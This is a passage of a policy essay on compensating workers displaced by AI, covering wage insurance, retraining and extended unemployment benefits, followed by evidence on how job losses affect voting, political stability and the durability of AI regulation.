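A layoff tax targets displacement most directly, but it would have to be large. An employer who saves several years' pay by dismissing someone early won't be deterred by a charge of a few months' pay. Employers could also avoid the tax by not replacing people who leave, which would worsen the hiring freezes that already hurt the young. Some would hesitate to hire permanent staff.

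Union contracts can limit automation more firmly than any of these taxes because they can forbid it. In February 2025, dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts ratified a six-year contract that bars fully automated terminals. They could win this because ships can't easily avoid the ports and a strike is very expensive. Few office workers have that much bargaining power, and young people looking for a first job aren't represented in the negotiations. A union of existing staff may therefore accept automation in return for a promise of no layoffs, which leaves employers free to shrink the occupation by not hiring.

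## Compensating displaced workers instead of slowing automation

Since the savings from AI can exceed what displaced workers lose, governments could let the technology spread and compensate the people it harms. So far they have mostly topped up lower wages, paid for retraining or extended unemployment benefits, and the results have varied widely, especially for older workers.

### How wage insurance works

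Wage insurance replaces part of the pay gap when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. The United States offered it to people aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs because of foreign competition, through a programme called Trade Adjustment Assistance. Younger workers in the programme could get extended unemployment benefits, but only while they retrained. Older workers could skip the training, take a job and claim wage insurance:

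yearly payment = ½ × (old pay − new pay)

Payments lasted up to two years and could not exceed $10,000 in total. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) gives the example of a worker whose pay falls from $50,000 a year to $40,000. The programme pays $5,000 a year, so the worker has $45,000 a year for two years and $40,000 after that.

The two years began when the worker found a job or when ordinary unemployment benefits ran out, usually after 26 weeks, whichever came first. Someone who took a year to find the same $40,000 job would collect for only about 18 months and get $7,500, so workers had a financial incentive to find work quickly.

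The programme did much less for better-paid people. A worker who went from $80,000 to $45,000 would lose $70,000 over two years and get $10,000 back. One who went from $90,000 to $60,000 would get nothing, because the programme covered only new jobs that paid $50,000 or less. Many office workers displaced by AI would run into these limits.

### What it did for people displaced around 50

Hyman and colleagues compared people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50, the qualifying age. Most lost them in mass layoffs, so they couldn't time the loss to come after their 50th birthday. Job prospects worsen gradually with age, so a sudden jump in employment at exactly 50 must come from a rule that changes at that age.

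Workers become eligible for wage insurance at 50, but American disability benefits also become easier to get at that age, which draws some people out of work. Hyman and colleagues therefore also studied workers whose plants had applied to the programme and been rejected. These workers faced the same disability rules but couldn't claim wage insurance. Subtracting their jump at 50 from the jump among approved workers leaves the effect of wage insurance.

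| Two years after job loss | Jump at 50, approved | Jump at 50, rejected | Effect of wage insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in work | +8.8 points | −7.7 points | 16.5 points |
| Earnings as a share of previous pay | +7.0 points | −7.1 points | 14.1 points |

Nearly half of the employment effect comes from the fall in employment among rejected workers at age 50, so the estimate is right only if the disability rules affect approved and rejected workers equally. A check at age 55 supports that assumption. Disability benefits again become easier to get at 55, while wage insurance stays the same. Employment among approved workers fell at that age by about as much as it had among rejected workers at 50.

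Over four years, eligibility raised earnings by $18,260, not counting the payments themselves. Workers just under 50 earned $68,630 in that time. About two-thirds of the gain came from more time in work. Eligible workers found jobs about three months sooner than ineligible workers, and the jobs paid no less. Hyman and colleagues think eligible workers were willing to accept lower pay, but also avoided the worse offers that people tend to get after a long time out of work.

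The gain from wage insurance is still small compared with the loss. Approved workers had earned about $45,000 a year before displacement, or $181,000 over four years. Workers just under age 50 earned about $112,000 less than that over the four years after it, and wage insurance would have recovered about a sixth of the shortfall. About one in five of them found no job within those four years, and eligibility made no detectable difference to that share.

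Wage insurance cost the government about $3,100 per eligible worker, including administration, but saved or raised about $10,800 through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts. A much larger scheme might do less well. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people filing new unemployment claims qualified, so employers had no reason to change the wages they offered. If most applicants could claim, some employers might offer less, and people who found work sooner might take jobs that others would have got.

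Similar schemes in Canada and Germany had little measurable effect, but few people used them. The Canadian scheme covered 75 percent of the gap between old and new pay but required full-time work within 26 weeks. In Germany, workers had to apply before starting the new job. The early American version also had a 26-week deadline, and few people claimed it. Under the later American rules, more than 30 percent of the eligible workers who found jobs took longer than 26 weeks to do so.

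### The programme in 2026

The American programme has been closing since 1 July 2022, when the Labor Department stopped investigating new applications. Only workers at plants it had already approved can still claim. According to the Employment and Training Administration's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, the department sent states $23,300 for wage supplements in fiscal year 2025, which would cover about four people at the earlier average of $5,600 per recipient.

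House Democrats introduced the *TAA Modernization Act* (2026) in March to restore Trade Adjustment Assistance as it stood in June 2021, and LegiScan lists the bill as still in committee. A group of senators had introduced the *Trade Adjustment Assistance Reauthorization Act of 2025* a year earlier. Under the June 2021 rules, someone displaced by AI alone would not qualify.

### Retraining older workers

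Older workers can gain as much from retraining as younger ones. In *The Impact of Community College Retraining on Older Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (2005) studied people in Washington State who lost their jobs in the early 1990s. They estimate that a year of community college raised long-term earnings by about 7 percent for men aged 35 and over and about 10 percent for women of that age. The effect on quarterly earnings was similar for younger workers, but older workers were less likely to enrol.

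They also had fewer years in which to earn back the cost. In a companion article, *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, the same economists express the return as

net gain = δ × [1 − (1 + r)⁻ᴺ] ÷ r − C

Here δ is the rise in yearly pay, N is the number of years left to work, r is the interest rate after inflation, and C is the cost of the course, including lost pay. Suppose a year of college raises pay by 7 percent, from $40,000 to $42,800, and fees are $4,000. At an interest rate of 2 percent, the result depends on age and on whether the student gives up a full year's pay or would have been unemployed for half the year.

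| Age | Years left | Value of the raise | Net gain, half a year's pay lost | Net gain, full year's pay lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 35 | $70,000 | $46,000 | $26,000 |
| 50 | 15 | $36,000 | $12,000 | −$8,000 |
| 60 | 5 | $13,000 | −$11,000 | −$31,000 |

The course pays off for the 50-year-old only if it fills time they would otherwise spend unemployed, which is a reason to offer places soon after a layoff. The older people who did enrol in Washington therefore probably expected unusually large gains, so others persuaded to enrol might gain less.

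Retraining on the usual scale can't make up for a large loss of pay. Jacobson and colleagues calculate that raising a displaced worker's pay from $25,000 back to $30,000 would take an investment of about $70,000, more than half of it in earnings lost during training. Typical public programmes spent about a tenth as much.

Evidence on retraining is mixed. In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues compared people who took federally funded training with similar people who received only job-search help. For workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, the gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 by 2022–24, mostly because they moved to less exposed work. But *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), an analysis of 23 million records from the same federal programme, found that participants rarely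 moved into work less exposed to automation and that many returned to their old field.

The two studies measure exposure differently, one by what AI can do and the other by how routine the work is, so both could be right. The first is better evidence of what training adds because it has a comparison group. However, people who choose training may be more determined than those who only want help finding a job. Neither average shows whether a 55-year-old gains as much as a 35-year-old.

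### When unemployment benefits become early retirement

Several European governments gave longer benefits to older workers who lost their jobs because they expected these workers to struggle to find new ones. The benefits protected their incomes but also led many to stop working permanently.

In June 1988 Austria extended unemployment benefits from one year to four in regions where the steel industry was shrinking. Claimants had to be at least 50 and to have worked for 15 of the previous 25 years. *Extended Unemployment Benefits and Early Retirement* (Inderbitzin, Staubli and Zweimüller, 2015) compares eligible people with those of other ages and in other regions, before, during and after the scheme. Among job losers aged 50 to 54, eligibility raised the share who never worked again by 15.6 percentage points. Most of the increase came from people who eventually moved to disability benefits.

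At ages 55 to 57 the increase was 14.5 points, but people left work by a different route. The share who used unemployment benefits to last until their pension rose by 24 points, while the share who went on to disability benefits fell by 9.5 points. Some people would have left work anyway and claimed from another programme. Inderbitzin and colleagues conclude that the scheme was probably too generous, unless people value protection from income loss much more than comparable studies suggest.

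In Germany, longer unemployment benefits also encouraged people to leave their jobs. Men could draw a pension at 60 after a spell of unemployment, and Gudgeon, Guzman-Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *When Institutions Interact*, found that many became unemployed at exactly the age that let their benefits last until 60. With 12 months of benefits, that age was 59. It fell to 57 years and 4 months when the government extended the maximum to 32 months. Almost a quarter of men born in 1935 were receiving unemployment benefits at 59. Employers helped arrange some of these exits through agreements with their staff.

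Gudgeon and colleagues estimate that under the rules of the early 1990s, an extra year of benefits raised unemployment by 2.5 percentage points at ages 56 to 59 but only 0.6 points at 52 to 55. For men born in 1935, each extra dollar of benefits for workers aged 50 and over cost the public budget $5.62 in total, because people who would otherwise have worked claimed benefits and paid less tax. For mid-career workers, the cost was $1.41.

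Stricter pension rules later made this route less attractive, so longer benefits would now cost less. Longer benefits may also help in ways these figures don't count, since pensions and benefits are one possible reason job loss raised death rates less among men close to retirement. Still, if AI led employers to cut staff quickly, a long benefit that ran straight into a pension would make it easy for them to shed their oldest workers at public expense.

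### Whether age should decide who qualifies

People just above and just below 50 have almost the same prospects, which makes the cut-off a good experiment but also hard to defend. If a 45-year-old and a 50-year-old both take a $10,000 annual pay cut that lasts until they are 65, the younger worker's total loss, discounted at 4 percent a year, is about $136,000 and the older worker's is about $111,000, but only the older worker gets the $10,000 in wage insurance.

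Legislators restricted wage insurance to older people partly because retraining might suit them less well. Age is also easy to verify. An age limit makes more sense for help with finding work, since job searches in the United States take longer only from about age 50, but a gradual scale would be fairer even for that help. If wage insurance covered 20 percent of the pay gap at age 40, rising evenly to 50 percent at 55, the 45-year-old would get $3,000 a year and the 50-year-old $4,000.

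Tenure predicts how far pay will fall better than age does. Four years after losing their jobs, workers in Washington State with about two years' tenure earned 10 percent less than before, compared with about 30 percent less for those with six years or more. Basing compensation on tenure would still favour older workers, but it would also cover a 45-year-old with 20 years' service. However, it would create its own cut-off, excluding a 55-year-old who had recently started again after an earlier layoff.

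Limiting compensation to certain industries is harder to justify. Long-serving workers who lost jobs outside manufacturing in Washington still earned about 20 percent less four years later, and Jacobson and colleagues argue that reserving help for particular manufacturing industries is unfair.

Wage insurance already adjusts to the size of the pay cut, which matters because losses vary so much among people of the same age. I would therefore drop the age limit and require a few years' tenure instead. The main risk is cost, because the evidence that the scheme pays for itself comes from people displaced around 50. Younger workers usually find jobs sooner, so there may be less unemployment for it to prevent. Wage insurance would also miss much of what the young lose. A 28-year-old who returns to work at their old wage has no pay gap to insure, even after missing a year of raises.

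### Proposals for people displaced by AI

Most recent proposals combine wage insurance with longer unemployment benefits.

| Who proposes it | What it would pay |
|---|---|
| Third Way, a centre-left think tank | Federal wage insurance aimed at mid- and late-career workers, and a guaranteed minimum unemployment benefit |
| Ioana Marinescu, an economist | Longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance for people displaced by AI, with an income guarantee if joblessness becomes widespread and lasting |
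| OpenAI | Unemployment benefits and wage insurance that rise automatically when displacement passes set thresholds |
| Anthropic | Capped wage insurance now, and longer unemployment benefits if unemployment nears 10 percent |

Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* argues that retraining alone may not replace the income lost by someone displaced at 56. Marinescu's plan, in *Resilient by Design*, puts more weight on getting people back to work if AI raises unemployment only briefly. The benefits OpenAI proposes would shrink again once conditions stabilised, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents its ideas as a starting point for discussion.

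Anthropic (2026) would also give Americans investment accounts, but acknowledges that these would grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon. If unemployment reached 10 percent, it would add monthly payments for people whose benefits had run out and, unusually, for new entrants who had searched for work without success. At that point it would also support rules to manage the pace of displacement. Both companies sell the technology that would cause the job losses, yet taxpayers would bear much of the cost of a government-funded scheme. The bill that Osmonbekov describes would instead tax AI companies, but would spend the money on creating jobs.

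Congress has been more cautious. Six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026 explicitly addressed AI's effects on work, and GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* reports that they mainly concern data collection and training.

Benefits reserved for people displaced by AI would need a way to identify them. Trade Adjustment Assistance investigators found it hard to separate job losses caused by foreign competition from those caused by automation, and employers seem reluctant to attribute layoffs to AI on official forms. Benefits that depend on the unemployment rate could come too late for older workers, many of whom stop looking for work and so are not counted as unemployed. Anthropic suggests also tracking how many people are in the labour force.

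Offering wage insurance to all displaced workers would avoid arguments about what caused each job loss. About 2.5 million Americans a year were displaced in 2023–25. If payments averaged about $3,000 per eligible worker, as in the trade programme, the insurance would cost roughly $7 billion a year before any savings. Even if every displaced worker received $5,600, the average for people who claimed, it would cost about $14 billion.

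## Job loss, political stability and the governance of AI

Job losses could make AI harder to govern, even where governments compensate some of the people affected. The argument is that losing work changes how people vote or protest, that those changes make politics less stable, and that unstable governments make poor rules for AI. Age matters to the first step because older people vote more and younger people protest more. Even if each of the three steps is 70 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is only about 34 percent.

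### Trade, robots and votes

Some of the best evidence about the first step comes from the China shock. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) compared American elections in areas with more and less exposure to Chinese imports. As in their research on jobs, they isolated the import growth that came from changes in China. Congressional districts often cut across local labour markets, so they divided each district by county and assigned each part the exposure of its local labour market. The table compares a district at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th.

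| Change between 2002 and 2010 | More exposed district, relative to less exposed |
|---|---|
| Turnout among registered voters | +2.6 points |
| Donations from left-leaning donors | +35% |
| Donations from right-leaning donors | +23% |
| Republican share of the two-party vote | −0.5 points |
| Chance of electing a Republican | +11.8 points |
| Chance of electing a conservative Republican | +14.6 points |
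| Chance of electing a moderate Democrat | −7.6 points |

The increases in turnout and left-leaning donations are unlikely to be due to chance. The estimate for a Republican win has a much wider range, from almost nothing to about 23 points. The changes in vote share and in moderate Democrats' chances are not statistically significant.

Republicans may have won more seats without winning more votes because their vote share rose in close districts and fell in safe ones. For example, if a party's share rises from 49 to 51 percent in one district and falls from 70 to 66 percent in another, its average share drops by one percentage point, but it holds two seats instead of one. The estimates for close and safe districts fit this explanation but are too imprecise to confirm it.

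Presidential elections are easier to compare because every county chooses between the same candidates. Between 2000 and 2008, the Republican share rose by about 0.9 points more in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. Between 2000 and 2016, it rose by about 1.0 point more.

Conservative Republicans gained in counties with a white, non-Hispanic majority. In other counties, liberal Democrats became 21.5 percentage points more likely to win by 2016, almost entirely at the expense of moderate Democrats. Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data this way raises the risk of a chance result, and they call their overall evidence "strong though not definitive".

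Studies of individual voters face a different problem. A machine operator who lost his job to a robot may now clean offices, so a survey that asks about his present job would count him as safe from automation. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, avoided this by estimating which job each person would probably have had before the robots arrived:

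exposureᵢ = R × Σⱼ pᵢⱼθⱼ

- R is how quickly employers in the person's country were adding robots before the election.
- pᵢⱼ is the chance that someone of person i's age, sex, education and region would have worked in occupation j in the early 1990s.
- θⱼ is how easily machines can do that occupation's work.

Suppose a man would have had a 60 percent chance of a factory job with a score of 0.8 and a 40 percent chance of a care job with a score of 0.2. His vulnerability is 0.56, whatever he does now. If the number of robots in his country grows by 10 percent, his exposure is 0.056.

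Anelli and colleagues applied the measure to voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015, and found that people more exposed to automation were more likely to support the radical right. Dolan (2022) reports in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds* that support for the radical left also rose, but by less. Stanig told Dolan that the decline of trade unions may be one reason the reaction favoured the right.

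People can also lose prospects without losing a job. Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Robotization and occupational mobility*, measured this by "career value", the lifetime earnings a worker can expect from an occupation in a given place, including the chance of moving to a better one. A job that pays $45,000 and often leads to management can have a higher career value than one that pays $48,000 and offers no advancement.

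One extra robot per 1,000 workers lowered local career values by about 1.5 percent, or $3,360, according to estimates from more than 18 million American résumés. A third of the fall came from fewer moves into better-paid occupations, and the rest from lower wages. Donald Trump's share of the vote in 2016 was about 0.67 percentage points higher where career values were one standard deviation lower, after accounting for the Republican vote in 2012.

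Local prospects and local politics can influence each other, so Petrova and colleagues estimated career values from the same occupations in distant labour markets. They are still rightly cautious about claiming that poor prospects caused the votes. Miners or machinists may share political views across the country for reasons unrelated to their prospects, and using data from distant places can't correct for that.

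### How much of populism economic shocks explain

The effects on vote share are small compared with the support that populist candidates receive. Margalit (2019) concludes in *Economic Insecurity and the Causes of Populism, Reconsidered* that economic insecurity explains only a modest share of that support. In *Economic causes of populism*, Margalit distinguishes a factor that changes the result of an election from one that explains most of the winner's votes. Britain voted to leave the European Union by less than four percentage points, so a shift of a few points because of lost jobs could have decided the referendum without explaining most of the 52 percent vote to leave.

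Autor and colleagues calculate that if Chinese imports had grown half as much, the Republican margin in the 2016 American presidential election would have been lower by 1.7 percentage points in Pennsylvania, 2.2 in Wisconsin and 1.8 in Michigan. Hillary Clinton would then have won all three states and the presidency, if nothing else about the election had changed.

Margalit's objection is convincing as an account of why people support populists. It does less damage to the argument about AI, because whoever wins an election makes the rules, however small the margin.

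*Does economic hardship really explain populism?*, a sceptical commentary, examines a meta-analysis of 36 causal studies with 144 estimates. All 36 studies found that economic insecurity increases populism, and several attribute about a third of its recent growth to economic shocks. This is compatible with Margalit's view, because a third of a party's growth can be a much smaller share of its total support. If a party grows from 10 to 16 percent of the vote and shocks cause a third of that growth, they account for two percentage points, or an eighth of its support. The meta-analysis also found signs of publication bias towards positive results, but the link between insecurity and populism remained after correcting for it.

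Margalit adds that surveys of individuals find only a weak link between people's economic position and populist voting. The link may look weak partly because exposure is measured by a person's current job, a problem Anelli and colleagues tried to solve. A weak overall link is also compatible with a large effect on a minority, just as age explains little of the variation in earnings losses even though risk can differ greatly by age.

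The deeper disagreement is over whether cultural discontent causes economic discontent or the reverse. Margalit argues that worries about immigration have little to do with voters' own finances, and that discontent with social change can itself make people unhappy about the economy. Guiso, Herrera and colleagues (2017), in *There is a cultural channel causing people to vote for populism*, argue instead that economic insecurity lowers trust in parties and hardens attitudes to immigrants, which then increase the populist vote. Studies of imports and robots avoid part of the difficulty of separating cause from effect, because voters' discontent with social change doesn't affect how productive Chinese factories are. These studies show that economic shocks can shift votes, but not that cultural change matters less.

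### Voting and protest at different ages

Older people are more likely to vote than younger people in most democracies, so a shift in opinion of the same size changes more votes among them. Suppose 70 of every 100 people aged 60 vote, compared with 35 of every 100 aged 23. If job loss makes one voter in ten switch parties, it changes seven votes in the older group and three or four in the younger one.

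But losing economic security may also stop people from voting. Guiso and colleagues estimate that someone who becomes economically insecure is 21 percentage points less likely to vote. If the drop were the same in both age groups, turnout would fall from 70 to 49 percent in the older group, a loss of 30 percent of its votes, and from 35 to 14 percent in the younger group, a loss of 60 percent. The estimate is not specific to any age, so the true difference could be larger or smaller.

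This can be consistent with the finding that turnout rose in districts exposed to Chinese imports, because most people in those districts do not lose their jobs. Closer and better-funded campaigns may bring these people to the polls while some of those who lost their jobs stay at home. Politicians would then respond more to the fears of people who still have jobs than to the needs of those who have lost them.

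Official election results don't record voters' ages, so neither Autor and colleagues nor Petrova and colleagues could directly observe which age groups changed their votes. Autor and colleagues did look at television audiences by age. Between 2004 and 2012, the conservative channel Fox News increased its share of cable news viewing by about 5 percentage points more in more exposed areas than in less exposed ones. It gained viewers in most age groups, and the gains were larger and more certain among white, non-Hispanic households. Age therefore seems to have mattered less than ethnicity for viewing, which may not reflect how people voted.

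Petrova and colleagues found that robots reduced career values most for workers with 6 to 20 years' experience. Less experienced workers could change direction more easily, and more experienced workers had skills and connections that made them harder to replace. If blocked careers cause populist voting, the most affected might be people from their late twenties to their early forties, rather than those in their fifties, who suffer the largest percentage losses when they are displaced. But the link between career values and Trump's vote was measured across whole areas, so it doesn't show that these workers changed their votes.

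The European robot study includes young people who never had a factory job to lose. Its exposure score is high for a young man without a degree in an industrial region, because someone like him would probably have found stable factory work a generation earlier. Stanig describes such young people as more disenchanted with democracy and more hostile to immigrants. However, because the score is partly based on age, the main result can't show whether a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old with the same exposure react equally strongly.

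There are hints that young people may react differently to AI. *From Aspiration to Disillusion?* (Inglese, 2025) uses a British survey that followed voters from 2017 to 2024 to test whether AI's threat to their job prospects pushes them towards the left and towards challenger parties. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) cites this research as a sign that the young may, if anything, move left, which would be a clear difference from the effect of robots.

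Protest depends less on numbers than elections do, so young people have more influence than their voter turnout suggests. Unemployed graduates are often well placed to organise because they have time, know others in the same position, and expected something better. In Tunisia, jobless graduates played a prominent part in the uprising that overthrew the government in January 2011. But Tunisians could not vote out their autocratic ruler, so their example is weak evidence of how unemployed graduates would behave in a democracy.

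Losing work to AI through hiring freezes rather than layoffs may also make young people less likely to protest. When a factory closes, its workers know each other and know whom to blame. Young applicants shut out by a hiring freeze may be just as angry, but they have no workplace to picket and never meet the thousands of others affected, and few can tell whether AI was the reason they were rejected.

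### Fear of losing work to AI

Very few people have lost a job because their employer openly replaced them with AI. Even if all 208,000 layoffs in Goldman Sachs' count were American, they would amount to about one for every 800 people in the US labour force over three and a half years. Allowing for hiring freezes, most people who worry about AI and jobs are worrying about something that hasn't happened to them yet.

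The fear that AI will destroy jobs can by itself affect attitudes to democracy. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* describes research by Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, who analysed a survey of more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries. In most countries, the prevailing view was that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. People who held that view were less satisfied with democracy and less politically active.

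Unhappy people may be gloomy about both AI and politics, so Granulo and colleagues also ran experiments in Britain and the United States. Some participants read about a future in which AI replaces workers, and others about one in which it creates jobs. Those who read about replacement expressed less trust in democratic institutions and less willingness to take part in politics concerning AI. The hopeful story may have caused some of the difference by raising trust, and a reaction to a short text may fade within days. Antoniades and colleagues doubt that such experiments predict how people vote, noting that Andrew Yang attracted little support when he ran for president in 2020 on the threat of technological unemployment.

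Losing a job may affect people's politics differently from the threat of losing one. *Automation and political realignment* (2025) used a survey that followed British people from 1991 to 2008. People in routine jobs, which were threatened by automation, did not become significantly more authoritarian, although the researchers had expected them to. Losing a job did change people's political values. If automation displaces more workers, the political effects could therefore be hard to predict from today's anxiety about job loss.

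The evidence on AI and voting is also mixed. Antoniades and colleagues compared American counties in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. The Democratic vote rose where AI-related vacancies grew faster relative to the number of unemployed people. A one-standard-deviation increase in this measure raised the vote by 3.4 points, with a larger effect in Republican-leaning areas. Antoniades and colleagues think that moderate voters rewarded the party in power for a better local economy, and that the new jobs attracted graduates, who tend to vote Democratic.

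This result comes from places that gained AI jobs, so it doesn't contradict the studies of robots and imports, which covered places that lost work. The effect is surprisingly large for a change of about a tenth of a percentage point in the share of vacancies, and fast-growing cities may have differed in ways the adjustments didn't account for.

*How does AI occupational exposure impact workers' political behaviour?* reports the opposite association in Europe. Across 26 countries, people in occupations more exposed to AI were more likely to support the radical right. Lower political trust and a tendency to blame immigrants for changes in the labour market seem to explain part of the link. But the surveys predate ChatGPT, so respondents can't have been reacting to the AI that has affected hiring since.

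AI may also affect different places from those that lost factories. Brookings finds that 62 of the 100 American counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024, including Manhattan, San Francisco and the county around Seattle. Many of these counties are in safe seats, where job losses would be unlikely to change which party wins. Job losses could still affect what kind of candidate the party elects, as competition from Chinese industry did when liberal Democrats replaced moderate ones in areas without a white majority.

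### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

AI did not decide the American midterms. About four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). Associated Press' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump’s economic policies* (2026) attributes Republican losses to rising prices. Before the election, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported a survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI.

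These answers may understate concern about AI and jobs, because a graduate who can't find work might reasonably name the economy rather than AI. But most voters were worried about petrol and grocery prices, which have little to do with automation.

Voters did have strong views about data centres. EconoTimes reports a separate poll in which 72 percent of people opposed an AI data centre in their community, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found large majorities opposed in its exit polls. This is weak evidence about jobs, because people may object to a data centre's noise or its use of electricity and water. It does show that hostility to AI can become widespread once people have something local to oppose.

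The age pattern is only suggestive. PBS News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes a poll of about 80,000 voters, in which young people were less likely to back Republicans for the House than they had been to back Trump in 2024. Weak hiring may have contributed, but young people also faced rising prices, and a president's party usually loses support in midterms. The comparison covers only people who voted, so it can't show whether young people without work stayed home.

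The absence of a clear effect on elections in 2026 is not very reassuring. Most of the growth in US imports from China had happened by 2008, yet exposed districts did not become more likely to elect Republicans until 2010. If AI follows the same pattern, its main effect on elections could come several years after the job losses.

### From polarisation to instability

A country can elect more extreme politicians and still count votes honestly, pass budgets and obey its courts. The American evidence shows polarisation, and the rise in turnout is normally a healthy sign. To show instability, researchers would need to find that job losses made people more willing to reject election results, use violence or support leaders who ignore the law.

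Europeans more exposed to robots were less satisfied with democracy and with their governments. Autor and colleagues cite de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, who found that far-right movements during the Great Depression had more success in European countries where the downturn lasted longer. They also cite Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, who found that financial crises polarise voting in legislatures only temporarily. The effects of Chinese competition, by contrast, were still visible in 2016.

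How long the losses last may therefore matter more than how suddenly they arrive. That makes displacement a concern, since the average displaced worker's pay stays low for many years. It is less clear that people who miss a first job will stay discontented, because most people who start work in a recession catch up within 10 to 15 years.

The political system also affects how much power discontented voters gain. A shift of a few percentage points decided the American presidency in 2016, whereas under proportional representation the same shift may give a populist party a few more seats in opposition. Margalit notes that far-right parties in such systems often take votes from other parties on the right, which leaves the balance between left and right almost unchanged. Job losses of the same size could therefore destabilise one country's politics and barely affect another's.

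### How unstable politics could weaken AI rules

The argument that AI governance needs stable politics rests partly on public trust. Fuchs calls the findings on fear of AI "a warning signal" because democratic legitimacy is declining just when democratic influence over AI is critical. If the people who most fear for their jobs stop taking part in debates about AI, companies and people who expect to gain from it will have more say over the rules. Regulators also need public trust when they ask people to accept technical judgements, such as whether a new system is safe to release.

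Another concern is that rules may not last. President Biden's executive order on AI survived for less than 15 months before President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ordinary laws are harder to repeal, but polarisation makes repeal more likely. A simple calculation illustrates the effect:

chance of surviving n elections = (1 − p × q)ⁿ

Suppose control of the government changes at half of all elections, and new governments repeal a rival's AI law one time in five. The law then has a 59 percent chance of surviving five elections. If new governments repeal it three times in five, the chance falls to 17 percent. A company that expects a safety law to disappear within a few years has less reason to build its systems around it.

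Moderates often broker the agreements that allow laws to outlast a change of government, and competition from Chinese imports seems to have cost moderate Democrats seats. However, AI job losses played no part in the revocation of Biden's executive order on AI. American politics was already polarised enough to make AI policy short-lived, so job losses would worsen an existing problem.

Governments under economic pressure may also want AI to spread faster. A minister facing high unemployment will find it hard to turn away a company that promises investment, even if its safety testing is poor. Voters in some American counties rewarded the party in power for local AI jobs, which suggests that politicians can gain votes by attracting this investment. But voters who lose work to AI might demand that governments restrict it.

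A crisis over jobs could leave governments less time for other risks. GZERO Media's *How AI will roil politics even if it creates more jobs* argues that the backlash will be fierce even if AI eventually creates more work than it destroys. It also argues that displaced professionals will have more influence than earlier victims of automation, because they already hold positions of relative power and can use social media. Politicians might then concentrate on protecting lawyers and analysts and neglect dangers with no organised group of victims, such as the misuse of AI to build weapons.

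### Whether backlash produces useful rules

The AI measures that American states have adopted so far mostly require disclosure. Political stability does not guarantee good rules, and public anger may be the only thing that persuades legislators to act. On this view, some backlash would help governance, because the public has mainly its votes to counter companies' money and lobbyists.

According to Autor and colleagues, Feigenbaum and Hall found that members of Congress from districts exposed to import competition became more likely to support protectionist bills. The effect was the same size in safe Democratic and safe Republican seats, and about twice as large in competitive ones. Voters who lose work can therefore change policy on the issue that hurt them, even where the same party keeps winning.

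That policy may still not help them much. Years of anger about trade did not save Trade Adjustment Assistance. Autor and colleagues describe a model by Gennaioli and Tabellini that could explain this. In the model, as globalisation advances, the main political conflict can shift from rich against poor to nationalists against cosmopolitans. People who lose from trade then demand more trade protection but less redistribution.

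Voters may also blame the wrong cause. Antoniades and colleagues cite research by Wu showing that American workers attribute their insecurity to trade and immigration more than to automation. If people displaced by AI do the same, the result may be tighter borders and no new rules for AI. Even anger at AI itself can lead to action that doesn't protect jobs. For example, a town that blocks a data centre may send it to the next county without saving any bookkeepers' jobs.

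Backlash probably works best for simple demands, such as advance notice of layoffs or a ban on automated terminals at a port. It is less likely to produce the technical detail and frequent revision that rules for testing advanced AI systems need. Simple demands also tend to favour people who already have jobs. California's final law, for example, makes employers report AI layoffs but not decisions to stop hiring. Older workers' greater voting power may not have been the reason for that difference.

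If displacement does destabilise politics, the remedy depends on why. Margalit supports many welfare and retraining policies on other grounds but doubts they would reduce populism much, since they don't address cultural discontent. Yet several studies in the meta-analysis found that redistribution does weaken support for populists. Timing may also matter, because payments that begin only after a layoff can't reassure people who fear one. A 50-year-old who knows in advance that wage insurance would cover half of any pay cut already has less to fear.
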